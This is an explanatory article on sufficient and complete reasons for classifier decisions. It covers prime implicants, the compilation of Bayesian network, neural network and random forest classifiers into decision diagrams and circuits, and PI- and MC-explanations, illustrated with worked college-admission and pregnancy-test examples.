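# Sufficient and complete reasons for classifier decisions: the symbolic approach of Shih, Choi, Darwiche and Hirth

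## What is a sufficient reason for a classifier's decision?

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "decline". A sufficient reason for one of its decisions is a minimal set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the input looks like. Suppose a college's classifier admits an applicant, and "passed the entrance exam and has work experience" is a sufficient reason. Then the applicant would still get in if anything else in the application were different, such as their grades or whether they had applied before.

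The symbolic approach finds sufficient reasons by replacing the classifier with a logical formula or circuit that gives the same output on every input, and then analyzing that formula or circuit. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced these reasons in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, for classifiers that decide by computing probabilities. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, added the complete reason, a single formula that contains every sufficient reason for a decision.

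### From a classifier to a formula

A classifier's features are its input variables. An instance is an assignment of a value to every feature, and the decision on an instance is the class the classifier gives it.

A classifier may compute many numbers between receiving an instance and giving an answer. One small classifier in the 2018 paper takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability of pregnancy, and answers "yes" if that probability passes a threshold such as 90%. Three positive-or-negative tests allow only eight instances, so a list of the eight answers describes the classifier's behaviour completely, without any probabilities. Shih and colleagues call this mapping from instances to answers the decision function. It is the same function whether a Bayesian network, a neural network or a person with a checklist computes it. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable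 AI*, likewise treats a classifier, for the purpose of explaining decisions, as a set of class formulas, one per class, each satisfied by exactly the instances in that class. With two classes, a single formula is enough, because its negation describes the other class.

Such a formula always exists when the features have finitely many values, since one can describe each positive instance in full and join the descriptions with "or". This method is impractical for a classifier with fifty yes/no features, which has about 10^15 possible instances, and finding a more compact formula is a separate problem.

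Darwiche and Hirth's running example is small enough to check by hand. Their classifier C1 decides on college admission from four yes/no features: E (passed the entrance exam), F (is a first-time applicant), G (has a good grade point average, or GPA) and W (has work experience). Its formula is

C1 = E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". An applicant must pass the exam and must also have applied before, have a good GPA or have work experience. Of the 16 possible applicants, C1 admits 7 and rejects 9.

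### Terms that guarantee a decision

A literal is a statement that a feature has a certain value, such as W or ¬F. A term is a conjunction of literals that do not contradict each other, such as E ∧ W. An instance is a term with one literal for every feature. For example, Darwiche and Hirth describe an applicant, Greg, who passed the exam, has applied before, has a poor GPA and has work experience. Greg is the instance E ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬G ∧ W.

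A completion of a term is a full instance that agrees with it. E ∧ W leaves the features F and G open, so it has four completions. A term is an implicant of a formula if every completion of the term satisfies the formula. C1 admits all four completions of E ∧ W, so E ∧ W is an implicant of C1. The literal E alone is not, because C1 rejects a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has a poor GPA and no work experience.

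Conditioning a formula on a term lets us check whether the term is an implicant without listing its completions. Conditioning C1 on a term τ, written C1|τ, means replacing every literal that τ makes true with 1 and every literal that τ makes false with 0. The term is an implicant exactly when the resulting formula is true for all values of the remaining features. Conditioning C1 on E ∧ W gives 1 ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ 1), which is 1 whatever F and G are, so E ∧ W is an implicant. Conditioning on E alone gives ¬F ∨ G ∨ W, which still depends on the other features, so E is not an implicant.

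An implicant can contain unnecessary literals. For example, E ∧ ¬F ∧ G is an implicant of C1, but G is unnecessary because E ∧ ¬F is also an implicant. A prime implicant is one in which every literal is necessary, so if any literal is removed, the rest no longer guarantee the decision. C1 has three prime implicants, and its negation, which describes the rejected applicants, has two.

| Prime implicant | Of which formula | In words | Completions |
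|---|---|---|---|
| E ∧ ¬F | C1 | passed the exam, applied before | 4 |
| E ∧ G | C1 | passed the exam, good GPA | 4 |
| E ∧ W | C1 | passed the exam, work experience | 4 |
| ¬E | ¬C1 | failed the exam | 8 |
| F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W | ¬C1 | first-time applicant, poor GPA, no work experience | 2 |

### The definition

A sufficient reason for a decision is a prime implicant that the instance satisfies. It is a prime implicant of the classifier's formula if the decision is positive, and of the formula's negation if the decision is negative.

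Greg satisfies two of the three prime implicants of C1, so his admission has two sufficient reasons, E ∧ ¬F and E ∧ W. Susan, another of Darwiche and Hirth's applicants, passed the exam, is applying for the first time, has a good GPA and has no work experience. Her admission has only one sufficient reason, E ∧ G, which is not one of Greg's.

A sufficient reason is a prime implicant whose literals all belong to the instance. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes prime implicants as global and sufficient reasons as local. A classifier's prime implicants are the same for every applicant, whereas an explanation must also be true of the applicant who asks. E ∧ G is sufficient for admission, but it doesn't explain why Greg was admitted, because it isn't true of him.

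A sufficient reason is subset-minimal, which means that no proper subset of it is enough to guarantee the decision, but it need not be the shortest sufficient reason. Suppose an applicant failed the exam, is applying for the first time, has a poor GPA and has no work experience. The rejection has two sufficient reasons, ¬E with one literal and F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W with three. Neither contains the other, so both count. From the longer one, the applicant can learn that passing the exam would not have been enough. Shih and colleagues write in their introduction of the "smallest subset" of features, but their formal definition requires only subset-minimality, and they point out that explanations of the same decision can differ in length.

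### Why there is always at least one

Every decision has a sufficient reason, and the simplest proof is a procedure for finding one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) give this algorithm in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. It starts with the whole instance, which guarantees its own decision. It then goes through the literals one at a time, deleting each one only if the remaining literals still guarantee the decision without it.

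The term left at the end still guarantees the decision, because no deletion broke the guarantee. It is also minimal. The procedure keeps a literal only if the term without it has a completion that receives the other decision. Later deletions only shorten the term, and a shorter term keeps all the old completions, so removing the literal at the end would still allow that completion.

For Greg, if the procedure goes through the features in the order E, F, G, W, it keeps E, deletes ¬F and ¬G, and keeps W, which leaves E ∧ W. In the reverse order, it deletes W first and ends with E ∧ ¬F. One pass therefore finds one sufficient reason, and the order of the features determines which one. If a classifier gives every instance the same class, the procedure deletes everything, and the sufficient reason is the empty term because the decision doesn't depend on any fact about the applicant.

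Darwiche and Hirth prove the same proposition without a procedure. Any formula is equivalent to the disjunction of all its prime implicants, so an instance that satisfies the formula must satisfy at least one of them.

The deletion procedure needs one check per literal. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is much harder in general, so Ignatiev and colleagues treat subset-minimal explanations as the more practical goal.

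### An old idea with several names

Prime implicants are much older than explainable AI. The philosopher W. V. Quine defined them in order to shorten formulas, a problem that had become interesting to engineers once Claude Shannon had matched logical formulas with electric circuits. A shorter formula meant a cheaper circuit. Quine (1952), in *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, proved that any simplest "or" of terms equivalent to a formula consists entirely of prime implicants, and he gave a mechanical way to list them. He returned to the subject in *On Cores and Prime Implicants of Truth Functions* (1959). (Readers who go back to the 1952 paper should know that Quine's "subsumes" runs the opposite way from Darwiche and Hirth's. For Quine the longer term subsumes the shorter one.)

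McCluskey (1956), in *Minimization of Boolean Functions*, made Quine's listing method systematic enough to program on a computer, with telephone exchanges and other switching circuits in mind. The method writes each positive instance as a string of ones and zeros, then merges any two strings that differ in a single place, putting a dash where they differ. With the features of C1 in the order E, F, G, W, the strings 1000 and 1001 merge into 100-, which then merges with 101- into 10--. Strings that cannot be merged further are the prime implicants. The seven positive instances of C1 reduce to 10--, 1-1- and 1--1, which are E ∧ ¬F, E ∧ G and E ∧ W.

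A simplified formula can leave out some prime implicants, but a full explanation of a decision needs every one that the instance satisfies. One of Quine's examples is a formula in p, q and r that is true unless all three have the same value. It has six prime implicants, but a simplest equivalent needs only three, for instance (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ r) ∨ (q ∧ ¬r). This shorter formula is fine for a circuit. But the instance p ∧ ¬q ∧ ¬r has two sufficient reasons, p ∧ ¬q and p ∧ ¬r, and the shorter formula omits the second. Darwiche and Hirth therefore warn against explaining decisions from such reduced lists.

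AI researchers used prime implicants well before anyone applied them to classifiers. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1992), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, used them to find faults in devices. The 1990 report version has an example with two inverters in a row, each of which should turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The input is 0 and the output is 1, but two working inverters would output 0. Three states fit the observation: only the first inverter is faulty, only the second is, or both are. Two short terms cover all three, "the first is faulty" and "the second is faulty", since the condition of the other inverter then makes no difference. De Kleer and colleagues call these minimal terms kernel diagnoses. A sufficient reason has the same structure, with features in place of components.

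Researchers gave the application to classifiers three names within about two years. Shih and colleagues used the term "prime-implicant explanation", or "PI-explanation". Ignatiev and colleagues came from the study of abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would explain it. In their version, the hypotheses are the instance's feature values, the observation is the classifier's output, and a set of constraints encoding the classifier connects the two. They showed that the minimal explanations are again prime implicants contained in the instance, and researchers in that line of work usually call them abductive explanations, or AXps. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) uses "weak AXp" for a set of feature values that guarantees the decision but may include unnecessary ones. Darwiche and Hirth preferred "sufficient reason", and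 their extended article, *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (2022), lists all three names as synonyms.

### Reading a decision diagram

A formula specifies what a classifier does, but it may be hard to compute with. Much of the work on sufficient reasons represents the same function as an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a graph of yes/no tests on features. Every path through the graph tests features in the same order, though it may skip some, and ends at one of two endpoints, "yes" (1) or "no" (0).

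With the order E, F, G, W, the OBDD for C1 has four tests:

- E: if negative, the answer is no; if positive, go to F.
- F: if negative, the answer is yes; if positive, go to G.
- G: if positive, the answer is yes; if negative, go to W.
- W: if positive, the answer is yes; if negative, the answer is no.

Greg's classification starts at E, which is positive, and moves to F, which is negative, giving a yes after two tests. The two literals on this path, E ∧ ¬F, happen to form one of Greg's sufficient reasons, but the literals on a path do not always do so. An applicant with all four features positive follows the path E, F, G, and E ∧ F ∧ G is not minimal. F is unnecessary, and the diagram tests it only because of the chosen variable order.

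What OBDDs offer is tractability. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare more than a dozen notations for logical functions by how compact they are and by which operations take only polynomial time in the size of the representation. A notation is tractable for an operation if the operation is cheap in this sense. For OBDDs, three operations that matter for explanation take time linear in the size of the diagram:

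- *Counting.* Work upwards from the endpoints and give each test the average of the values of its two branches. In C1 the test on W gets 1/2, G gets 3/4, F gets 7/8 and E gets 7/16. Seven of the 16 instances are positive.
- *Negating.* Swap the two endpoints.
- *Conditioning.* To fix a feature's value, redirect every edge that enters a test on that feature to the place where the chosen branch leads.

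Conditioning, counting and negation are enough to run the deletion procedure. A term guarantees admission, and so is an implicant, exactly when all the instances that remain after conditioning the diagram on it are positive, which we can check by counting the positive ones. For a rejection, we run the same check on the negated diagram. With n features, n such checks produce a sufficient reason.

Queries on the diagram are fast relative to its size, but the definition doesn't limit that size. Darwiche and Marquis describe the general strategy as doing as much of the computation as possible in a single compilation step, whose result many later queries can reuse. For a classifier that computes with probabilities or network weights, most of the difficulty lies in that step.

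## How can a probabilistic or neural classifier be turned into a logical circuit?

The obvious way to turn a classifier into a decision diagram is to draw a tree that branches on each feature in turn and run the classifier at every leaf. With n yes/no features, this takes 2^n runs. A practical compilation algorithm has to detect that two branches will lead to the same answers well before it reaches the leaves, so that they can share one part of the diagram. The test for this depends on the kind of classifier.

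### Naive Bayes: adding up evidence

A naive Bayes classifier starts from a prior, the probability of the class before it sees any features, and updates it on each feature separately, assuming that the features are independent given the class. Chan and Darwiche showed how to compile such classifiers into decision diagrams in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012, originally a 2003 conference paper). Their example is the three-test pregnancy classifier from the previous section, with a prior of 0.87 and a threshold of 0.90. The tests are U (a urine test), B and S.

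The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the prior of 0.87 becomes 1.90 and the threshold of 0.90 becomes 2.20. Each test result then adds a fixed amount to the total, called its weight of evidence. For instance, a positive urine test has probability 0.73 if the patient is pregnant and 0.107 if not, so it adds ln(0.73/0.107) = 1.92. The full set of weights is:

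| Test | A positive result adds | A negative result adds |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1.92 | −1.20 |
| B | 1.80 | −0.91 |
| S | 4.50 | −2.29 |

The classifier outputs "yes" if the total is at least 2.20. A patient with positive U and B but negative S has a total of 1.90 + 1.92 + 1.80 − 2.29 = 3.33, so the output is "yes".

Changing the prior's log-odds shifts all eight totals by the same amount. The lowest total among the "yes" instances is the 3.33 above, and the highest among the "no" instances is 0.62 (positive U, negative B and S). The prior's log-odds can therefore fall by up to 1.13, or rise by anything less than 1.58, without any instance crossing the threshold. This means that every prior probability from 0.684 up to (but not including) 0.970 produces the same eight decisions. Chan and Darwiche call this range the equivalence interval.

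The tests' error rates can also change somewhat without changing any decision. For example, cutting the urine test's false-negative rate from 27% to 10% and its false-positive rate from 10.7% to 5% would make it a much better test, but the classifier would still make the same decisions.

### Merging sub-classifiers

Fixing some of the features leaves a smaller naive Bayes classifier. The remaining features keep their weights, and only the prior changes. Fixing U as positive and B as negative leaves a classifier on S alone with a prior of 0.948. If U is negative and B is positive instead, the prior is 0.924.

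These priors differ, but the decisions don't. A classifier on S alone answers "yes" to a positive S and "no" to a negative S whenever its prior log-odds x satisfies x + 4.50 ≥ 2.20 and x − 2.29 < 2.20. That works out to any prior between about 0.091 and 0.989. Both 0.948 and 0.924 lie in this interval, so the two sub-classifiers are the same function and the diagram needs only one node for them. (The interval from 0.684 to 0.970 is no use here, since it belongs to the full three-test classifier. Every sub-classifier has its own.)

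If U and B are both negative, the new prior is 0.449, which is also in the interval, so this branch leads to the same node. If both are positive, the new prior is 0.996, which is outside it. Even a negative S can't bring the total below the threshold, and the answer is always yes. The whole classifier therefore comes down to

S ∨ (U ∧ B)

with no probabilities left in it.

Chan and Darwiche's algorithm does this systematically, by depth-first search:

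1. The "yes" endpoint gets the interval of all log-odds from the threshold upwards, and the "no" endpoint gets everything below.
2. When the algorithm finishes a node, it computes the node's interval from those of its children. It shifts each child's interval by the weight of the feature value that leads there, then takes the overlap, as in the calculation for S above.
3. It stores finished nodes by depth. On reaching a new branch, it adds up the log-odds so far and searches the stored nodes at that depth for one whose interval contains the total. If there is one, it connects the branch to that node and skips everything below.

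The algorithm merges two branches only when they compute the same function, so the finished diagram gives the same decision as the classifier on every instance. Anything we prove about the diagram, including that a term is a sufficient reason, is also true of the classifier.

### How large the diagram can get

The number of nodes at depth k is at most the number of ways to fix the first k features, and also at most the number of different functions on the remaining features. Suppose the remaining features have m instances. Raising the prior moves the totals of those instances up together, and they cross the threshold one after another, so varying the prior can produce at most m + 1 functions.

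The first limit is smaller near the top of the diagram and the second is smaller near the bottom, and they are about equal halfway down. For n features with at most b values each, this gives O(b^(n/2)) nodes, and the algorithm takes O(n·b^(n/2)) time. With 50 yes/no features, b^(n/2) is 2^25, or about 34 million, while the number of instances is about 10^15. Chan and Darwiche regarded 50 features as about the practical limit in the worst case.

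Diagrams for real classifiers were usually smaller than the bound. One classifier that Chan and Darwiche trained on a mushroom dataset had 22 features and about 10^14 possible instances. The bound for its diagram was 10^8 nodes, but the smallest diagram had 43,638. The largest diagram in their real-world tests had about 60,000 nodes and took less than five seconds to build. Feature order mattered only moderately, since the worst order they tried gave a diagram at most about twice the size of the smallest.

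### Why compilation is hard in general

Shih and colleagues proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time method for doing so would also give polynomial-time methods for many other problems where none is known.

Their proof uses number partitioning, which asks whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They turn such a list into a naive Bayes classifier with one yes/no feature per integer. Each feature adds its integer to the log-odds if it is present and subtracts it if absent. The prior is even, and the classifier answers "yes" only if the total is strictly above zero.

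Every instance is now a way of splitting the list into two groups, and its total is the difference between their sums. Flipping all the features reverses the sign of the total. So if no equal split exists, exactly half the instances are positive. If one exists, some totals are zero, and fewer than half the instances are positive. The list 1, 2, 4 has no equal split, and four of its eight instances are positive. The list 1, 2, 3 has an equal split (1 + 2 = 3), and three of its eight instances are positive.

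Counting the positive instances of a decision diagram takes linear time. If we could always compile the classifier into one in polynomial time, we could solve the partitioning problem in polynomial time by counting its positive instances.

The hard cases need integers with many digits, though. If all the weights are small integers, many branches arrive at the same running total and can share a node. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound of O(nW) on the size of the diagram needed when the weights and threshold are integers whose absolute values add up to W.

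### Networks with hidden variables

Bayesian networks often have hidden variables between the class and the features. For example, a disease may cause an internal condition that affects several test results. The features are then no longer independent given the class, so fixing one of them changes the probabilities of others as well as the prior.

The simplest case is a latent-tree classifier, a tree with the class at the root, the features at the leaves and hidden variables in between. Shih and colleagues' algorithm picks one branch of the tree and fixes all the features under it. This leaves a smaller latent-tree classifier with a new prior, which the algorithm can compare with others as before. The algorithm always takes the smallest branch, which holds at most half of the remaining features, but it must work through the whole branch before it can merge. In the worst case, it has b^(n/2)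 nodes halfway through and must expand another n/4 features before merging, which gives a size bound of O(b^(3n/4)). If the features are spread evenly over the root's branches, the bound drops back to b^(n/2).

In 2019, Shih, Choi and Darwiche extended the idea to yes/no classifiers based on Bayesian networks of any structure. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) describes their algorithm as arranging the features in a sequence of blocks. Between consecutive blocks, a single hidden variable must carry all the information that the earlier blocks and the class have about the later ones. The algorithm compares sub-classifiers at these points and merges equivalent ones.

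Zhang and Darwiche's own algorithm drops the single sequence and arranges the features in a tree, which it takes from a standard data structure for probability calculations in Bayesian networks. Its main saving comes from stopping early. Suppose the algorithm has fixed some features to the values u and has yet to fix the rest, v. Suppose also that a set of hidden variables, with joint values s, separates the remaining features from the class and from u. Then, for any two classes y and y′,

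P(y, u, v) − P(y′, u, v) = Σ_s [P(y, u, s) − P(y′, u, s)] · P(v | s)

The brackets don't involve v. Two yes/no hidden variables give four brackets to compute, however many features remain. If all the brackets are zero or negative for some rival class y′, then y can't win whatever the remaining features are, and the algorithm can discard every completion at once. If they are all positive against every rival, y must win. The search has to continue only when the signs are mixed.

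The algorithm builds a circuit for the instances that are *not* in the class, then negates it by swapping "and" with "or" and flipping each literal. It does this because later steps in computing explanations depend on the circuit being or-decomposable, meaning that the inputs of every or-gate share no features.

Zhang and Darwiche compared their program with the 2019 one on 554 problems, built from five networks with between 13 and 30 features in use. With a limit of four hours per problem, the new program solved 492 and the old one 166. The new program is in Python and the old one in Java, which is usually the faster language, so the improvement probably comes from the algorithm. Four harder problems, all with 22 yes/no features from a network called andes, show the range:

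| Target variable | Time, 2019 algorithm | Time, 2026 algorithm | Nodes, 2019 | Nodes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 3 h 15 min | 12 s | 47 | 5 |
| CNBG | 6 h 46 min | 30 s | 2,893 | 2,453 |
| VKE | 7 h 38 min | 4 min 22 s | 2,107 | 1,725 |
| MDA | 7 h 24 min | 32 min 16 s | 5,454 | 2,894 |

The circuits are much smaller than the sets of instances they describe. For CNBG, a circuit with 2,453 nodes represents 1,719,892 positive instances out of 4,194,304. The gain is mostly in time, ranging from about 14-fold for MDA to almost 1,000-fold for TK.

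The algorithm covers any number of classes, but its speed on large multi-class problems is untested. All 554 problems in the paper have only two classes, because the older program can't handle more. The paper's only multi-class classifier is a worked example with three disease types and 18 instances.

### Neural networks with yes/no signals

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through an activation function. Shi and colleagues consider networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose activation function is a step, so that each neuron outputs 1 if its total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. One of their neurons outputs 1 when

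1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

If C is 0, the neuron reaches its threshold when A or B is 1. If C is 1, both must be 1. The neuron therefore computes the formula (¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B).

A neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold does the same calculation as a naive Bayes classifier in log-odds, so Chan and Darwiche's algorithm can compile it too. Connecting the compiled neurons in the same way as the original ones gives a circuit for the whole network. This circuit is correct but not yet tractable. For example, we can't count its positive instances efficiently. Shi and colleagues therefore convert it, gate by gate from the inputs up, into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which is related to the OBDD but branches on whole formulas instead of single features and can be exponentially smaller. Combining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, although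 a long series of combinations can still produce a very large SDD.

They tried this on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. The small network had two layers of filters, which reduced the image to a 3 by 3 grid, and a single output neuron. It told 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy. The compiled SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, and it gives the same answer as the network for all 2^256 possible images.

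Shi and colleagues then took an image of a 0 that the network had classified correctly and computed its shortest sufficient reason, which consisted of three white pixels. As long as those three stay white, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. They filled in the other pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They did the same in reverse with an image of a 1.

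The three pixels are a correct explanation of a network that had learned very little about the shape of a 0. Shi and colleagues conclude that it had only found pixels that separate the two digits well in the training images. The circuit also showed that a block of pixels near the middle of the image could never affect the output, because only one filter took them as input and the output didn't depend on that filter.

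Shi and colleagues trained their network with smooth activation functions, then replaced these with step functions before compiling it. The circuit is therefore guaranteed to match the step version, but not the network as trained. A user would have to deploy the step version for the explanations to apply.

Rounding the weights raises the same issue. Shi and colleagues rounded the weights and used the integer method to compile single neurons with 256 inputs, far more than the exact algorithm can handle in the worst case. Such a neuron told 0s from 1s with about 97.8% accuracy at one digit of precision and 98.6% at two. The size of the diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits, and all ten attempts at five digits ran out of memory. Low precision reduced accuracy only slightly here, so it is sensible to round first and then treat the rounded neuron as the classifier.

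Binarized networks restrict the weights as well as the signals to two values. Shih, Darwiche and Choi worked on these networks in 2019 using a different technique, Angluin-style learning, which builds a description of a function from the answers to queries about it.

### Random forests

A decision tree is easy to turn into a formula. Each path from the root to a leaf is a term, and joining the paths that end in a given class with "or" gives the class formula. This also works for numeric features, because a tree compares them with only finitely many cut-off points. If a tree tests X only against 2 and 6, all that matters about X is whether it is below 2, from 2 up to 6, or at least 6.

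A random forest is a collection of trees that vote. Choi, Shih and colleagues (*On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*, 2020) encode one by feeding the trees' formulas into a majority gate, and they cite Audemard, Koriche and Marquis (2020) for the same idea. Their paper includes no experiments and focuses mainly on a pitfall in handling features with several intervals. Many logic tools accept only yes/no variables, so a common encoding gives each interval its own variable and adds the constraint that exactly one of them is true.

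This encoding works well for checking whether a formula can be satisfied, but it can give the wrong prime implicants. Suppose X and Y have three intervals each, and an instance is positive if X or Y is in its first interval. Then "X is in its first interval" guarantees a positive decision, but not in the encoded version, because the variables for Y could break the constraint by taking an impossible combination, such as two intervals at once. Choi and colleagues fix this by turning the constraint into a condition ("if exactly one interval is true for each feature, then the formula holds") and by expressing each literal through the intervals it rules out.

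The majority gate is the expensive part. Written out naively, "at least 50 of these 100 trees vote yes" is enormous. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, build it from a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each take two values and output the larger and then the smaller. For 0s and 1s, the larger value is the "or" of the inputs and the smaller is the "and". So we can feed in formulas instead of numbers, and each comparator becomes one or-gate and one and-gate. Sorting puts all the 1s first, which means that the fourth output is true exactly when at least four inputs are. With eight trees and two classes, the fourth output is the class formula. (A four-four tie puts the instance in both classes. In Ji and Darwiche's tests fewer than 1% of instances belonged to more than one class.)

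With three or more classes, whether a class wins depends on how the other votes are split. Four votes out of ten win against three and three, but lose against one and five. Ji and Darwiche therefore compare the classes in pairs. Class c has at least as many votes as class d exactly when the number of trees that vote for c, plus the number that don't vote for d, is at least the number of trees n. They sort the 2n formulas for these votes and non-votes, take the n-th output, and join the results for all rivals d with "and".

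This method is fast, taking at most 7.11 seconds to build the circuits for all classes on each of 19 standard datasets, with 15 to 100 trees of depth at most 4. With 1,000 trees, the slowest case took 324 seconds and produced 3.8 million nodes. Ji and Darwiche compare this with a method by Gossen and Steffen that turns the forest into a single decision diagram. For a forest of 100 trees on the ecoli dataset, the new circuits had 83,106 nodes and took 7 seconds, against 1.1 million nodes and 3,297 seconds for the older method. The older method produced smaller diagrams on four simple datasets. Ji and Darwiche took its figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning it, so the times come from different machines, but hardware alone can't explain a difference of several hundred-fold.

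These circuits are not yet in a form that lets explanations be computed efficiently. To get such a form, Ji and Darwiche run the same sorting network on decision graphs. Each comparator must then combine two graphs into a new one while tracking which feature values are still possible on each path, which takes far longer. They know of no useful bound on how long this can take. The table gives averages per class for some of their forests.

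| Dataset | Trees | Plain circuit: nodes | Seconds | Decision graphs: nodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 100 | 2,355 | 0.1 | 39 | 1.1 |
| iris | 100 | 8,851 | 0.7 | 119 | 3.9 |
| banknote | 100 | 3,080 | 0.1 | 1,783 | 14.4 |
| shuttle | 50 | 9,987 | 0.7 | 29,637 | 125.9 |
| ann-thyroid | 100 | 9,407 | 0.7 | 293,176 | 2,227.6 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 1,576 | 0.1 | 2,560,011 | 3,154.9 |

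The number of trees is a poor predictor of how hard the conversion is. A hundred trees for iris, which has four features, yield only 119 nodes, presumably because the trees largely repeat each other. Twenty-five trees for wine-recog, which has 13 features, yield 2.6 million nodes and take almost an hour per class. For waveform-21, which has 21 features, Ji and Darwiche report results for only nine trees.

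Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that methods that pass an encoding of the forest to a logic solver, without compiling it, can handle more trees. But these methods are usually designed to find one explanation at a time. Shi and colleagues describe the same trade-off for neural networks. A solver works well for checking whether an instance with some property exists, but counting such instances, or averaging over all of them, requires a compiled circuit or something equally powerful.

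## How did Shih, Choi and Darwiche explain decisions in 2018?

A compiled decision diagram reproduces a classifier's decisions but does not explain them. Shih and colleagues proposed two kinds of explanation that a program can compute from the diagram: the sufficient reason, which they called a PI-explanation, and the minimum-cardinality explanation, or MC-explanation. An MC-explanation is the smallest group of positive features that can keep a positive decision positive when all the other features are negative. They introduced both kinds using a small college-admissions classifier.

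### The 2018 admissions classifier

The classifier differs from C1, the running example from the first section, but uses the same four features: W (has work experience), F (is a first-time applicant), E (passed the entrance exam) and G (has a good GPA). It is a naive Bayes classifier with a prior probability of admission of 0.30, and it admits an applicant if the probability of admission given all four features is at least 0.50.

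A feature's false-positive rate is the probability that an applicant in the "reject" class has the feature, and its false-negative rate is the probability that an applicant in the "admit" class lacks it. The last two columns show these rates converted into weights of evidence, the amounts that each value of the feature adds to the log-odds of admission.

| Feature | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Positive value adds | Negative value adds |
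|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.26 | −3.11 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.25 | −0.98 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.35 |
| G | 0.11 | 0.03 | 2.18 | −3.39 |

Consider an applicant who has work experience and a good GPA, but who has applied before and failed the exam. For each class, we multiply the prior by the probability of each of the four values:

- Admit: 0.30 × 0.96 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 0.050285
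- Reject: 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.11 = 0.005236

The probability of admission is the first product divided by the sum of the two, 0.050285 / 0.055521 = 0.9057. This is above 0.50, so the classifier admits the applicant.

C1 would reject the same applicant, because it requires a pass in the exam. The two classifiers also treat first-time applicants in opposite ways. Being one can only hurt under C1 and can only help here. Doing the same calculation for all 16 possible applicants gives six admissions, and they are exactly the applicants who satisfy

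(W ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ F ∧ E) ∨ (F ∧ E ∧ G)

### Two questions about one decision

An MC-explanation of a positive instance x is a positive instance x\*. Every feature that is positive in x\* must also be positive in x, and no positive instance that meets this condition may have fewer positive features than x\*. To find one, we turn as many of the applicant's positive features negative as we can without losing the admission, and leave the negative features unchanged. Shih and colleagues hold the remaining positive features responsible for the decision.

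For a negative instance, the definition is the mirror image. We turn negative features positive, as many as possible, while the decision stays negative.

A PI-explanation, as a sufficient reason, answers a different question: which of the instance's values make all the others irrelevant?

For a student with all four features positive, the decision to admit has one MC-explanation, the instance with W and G positive and F and E negative. With work experience and a good GPA, the student would still have been admitted even if they had applied before and failed the exam. But the decision has three PI-explanations: W ∧ G, W ∧ F ∧ E and F ∧ E ∧ G. The two longer ones contain information that the MC-explanation leaves out. For example, W ∧ F ∧ E means that this student would have been admitted even with a poor GPA.

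The table gives both kinds of explanation for every applicant. Instances list the features in the order W, F, E, G, and the PI-explanations leave out the "and" signs.

| Instance | Probability of admission | Admit? | MC-explanations | PI-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − − − − | 0.0002 | no | (− − + +) (− + − +) (− + + −) (+ − + −) (+ + − −) | ¬W¬F, ¬W¬E, ¬W¬G, ¬F¬G, ¬E¬G |
| − − − + | 0.0426 | no | (− − + +) (− + − +) | ¬W¬F, ¬W¬E |
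| − − + − | 0.0006 | no | (− − + +) (− + + −) (+ − + −) | ¬W¬F, ¬W¬G, ¬F¬G |
| − − + + | 0.1438 | no | (− − + +) | ¬W¬F |
| − + − − | 0.0016 | no | (− + − +) (− + + −) (+ + − −) | ¬W¬E, ¬W¬G, ¬E¬G |
| − + − + | 0.2933 | no | (− + − +) | ¬W¬E |
| − + + − | 0.0060 | no | (− + + −) | ¬W¬G |
| − + + + | 0.6105 | yes | (− + + +) | FEG |
| + − − − | 0.0354 | no | (+ − + −) (+ + − −) | ¬F¬G, ¬E¬G |
| + − − + | 0.9057 | yes | (+ − − +) | WG |
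| + − + − | 0.1218 | no | (+ − + −) | ¬F¬G |
| + − + + | 0.9732 | yes | (+ − − +) | WG |
| + + − − | 0.2552 | no | (+ + − −) | ¬E¬G |
| + + − + | 0.9890 | yes | (+ − − +) | WG |
| + + + − | 0.5642 | yes | (+ + + −) | WFE |
| + + + + | 0.9971 | yes | (+ − − +) | WG, WFE, FEG |

The second row describes a rejected student whose only positive feature is a good GPA. This rejection has two MC-explanations. According to the first, passing the exam would not have been enough to get in. According to the second, being a first-time applicant would not have been enough either. The two together would have been enough, because the classifier admits the applicant with F, E and G positive.

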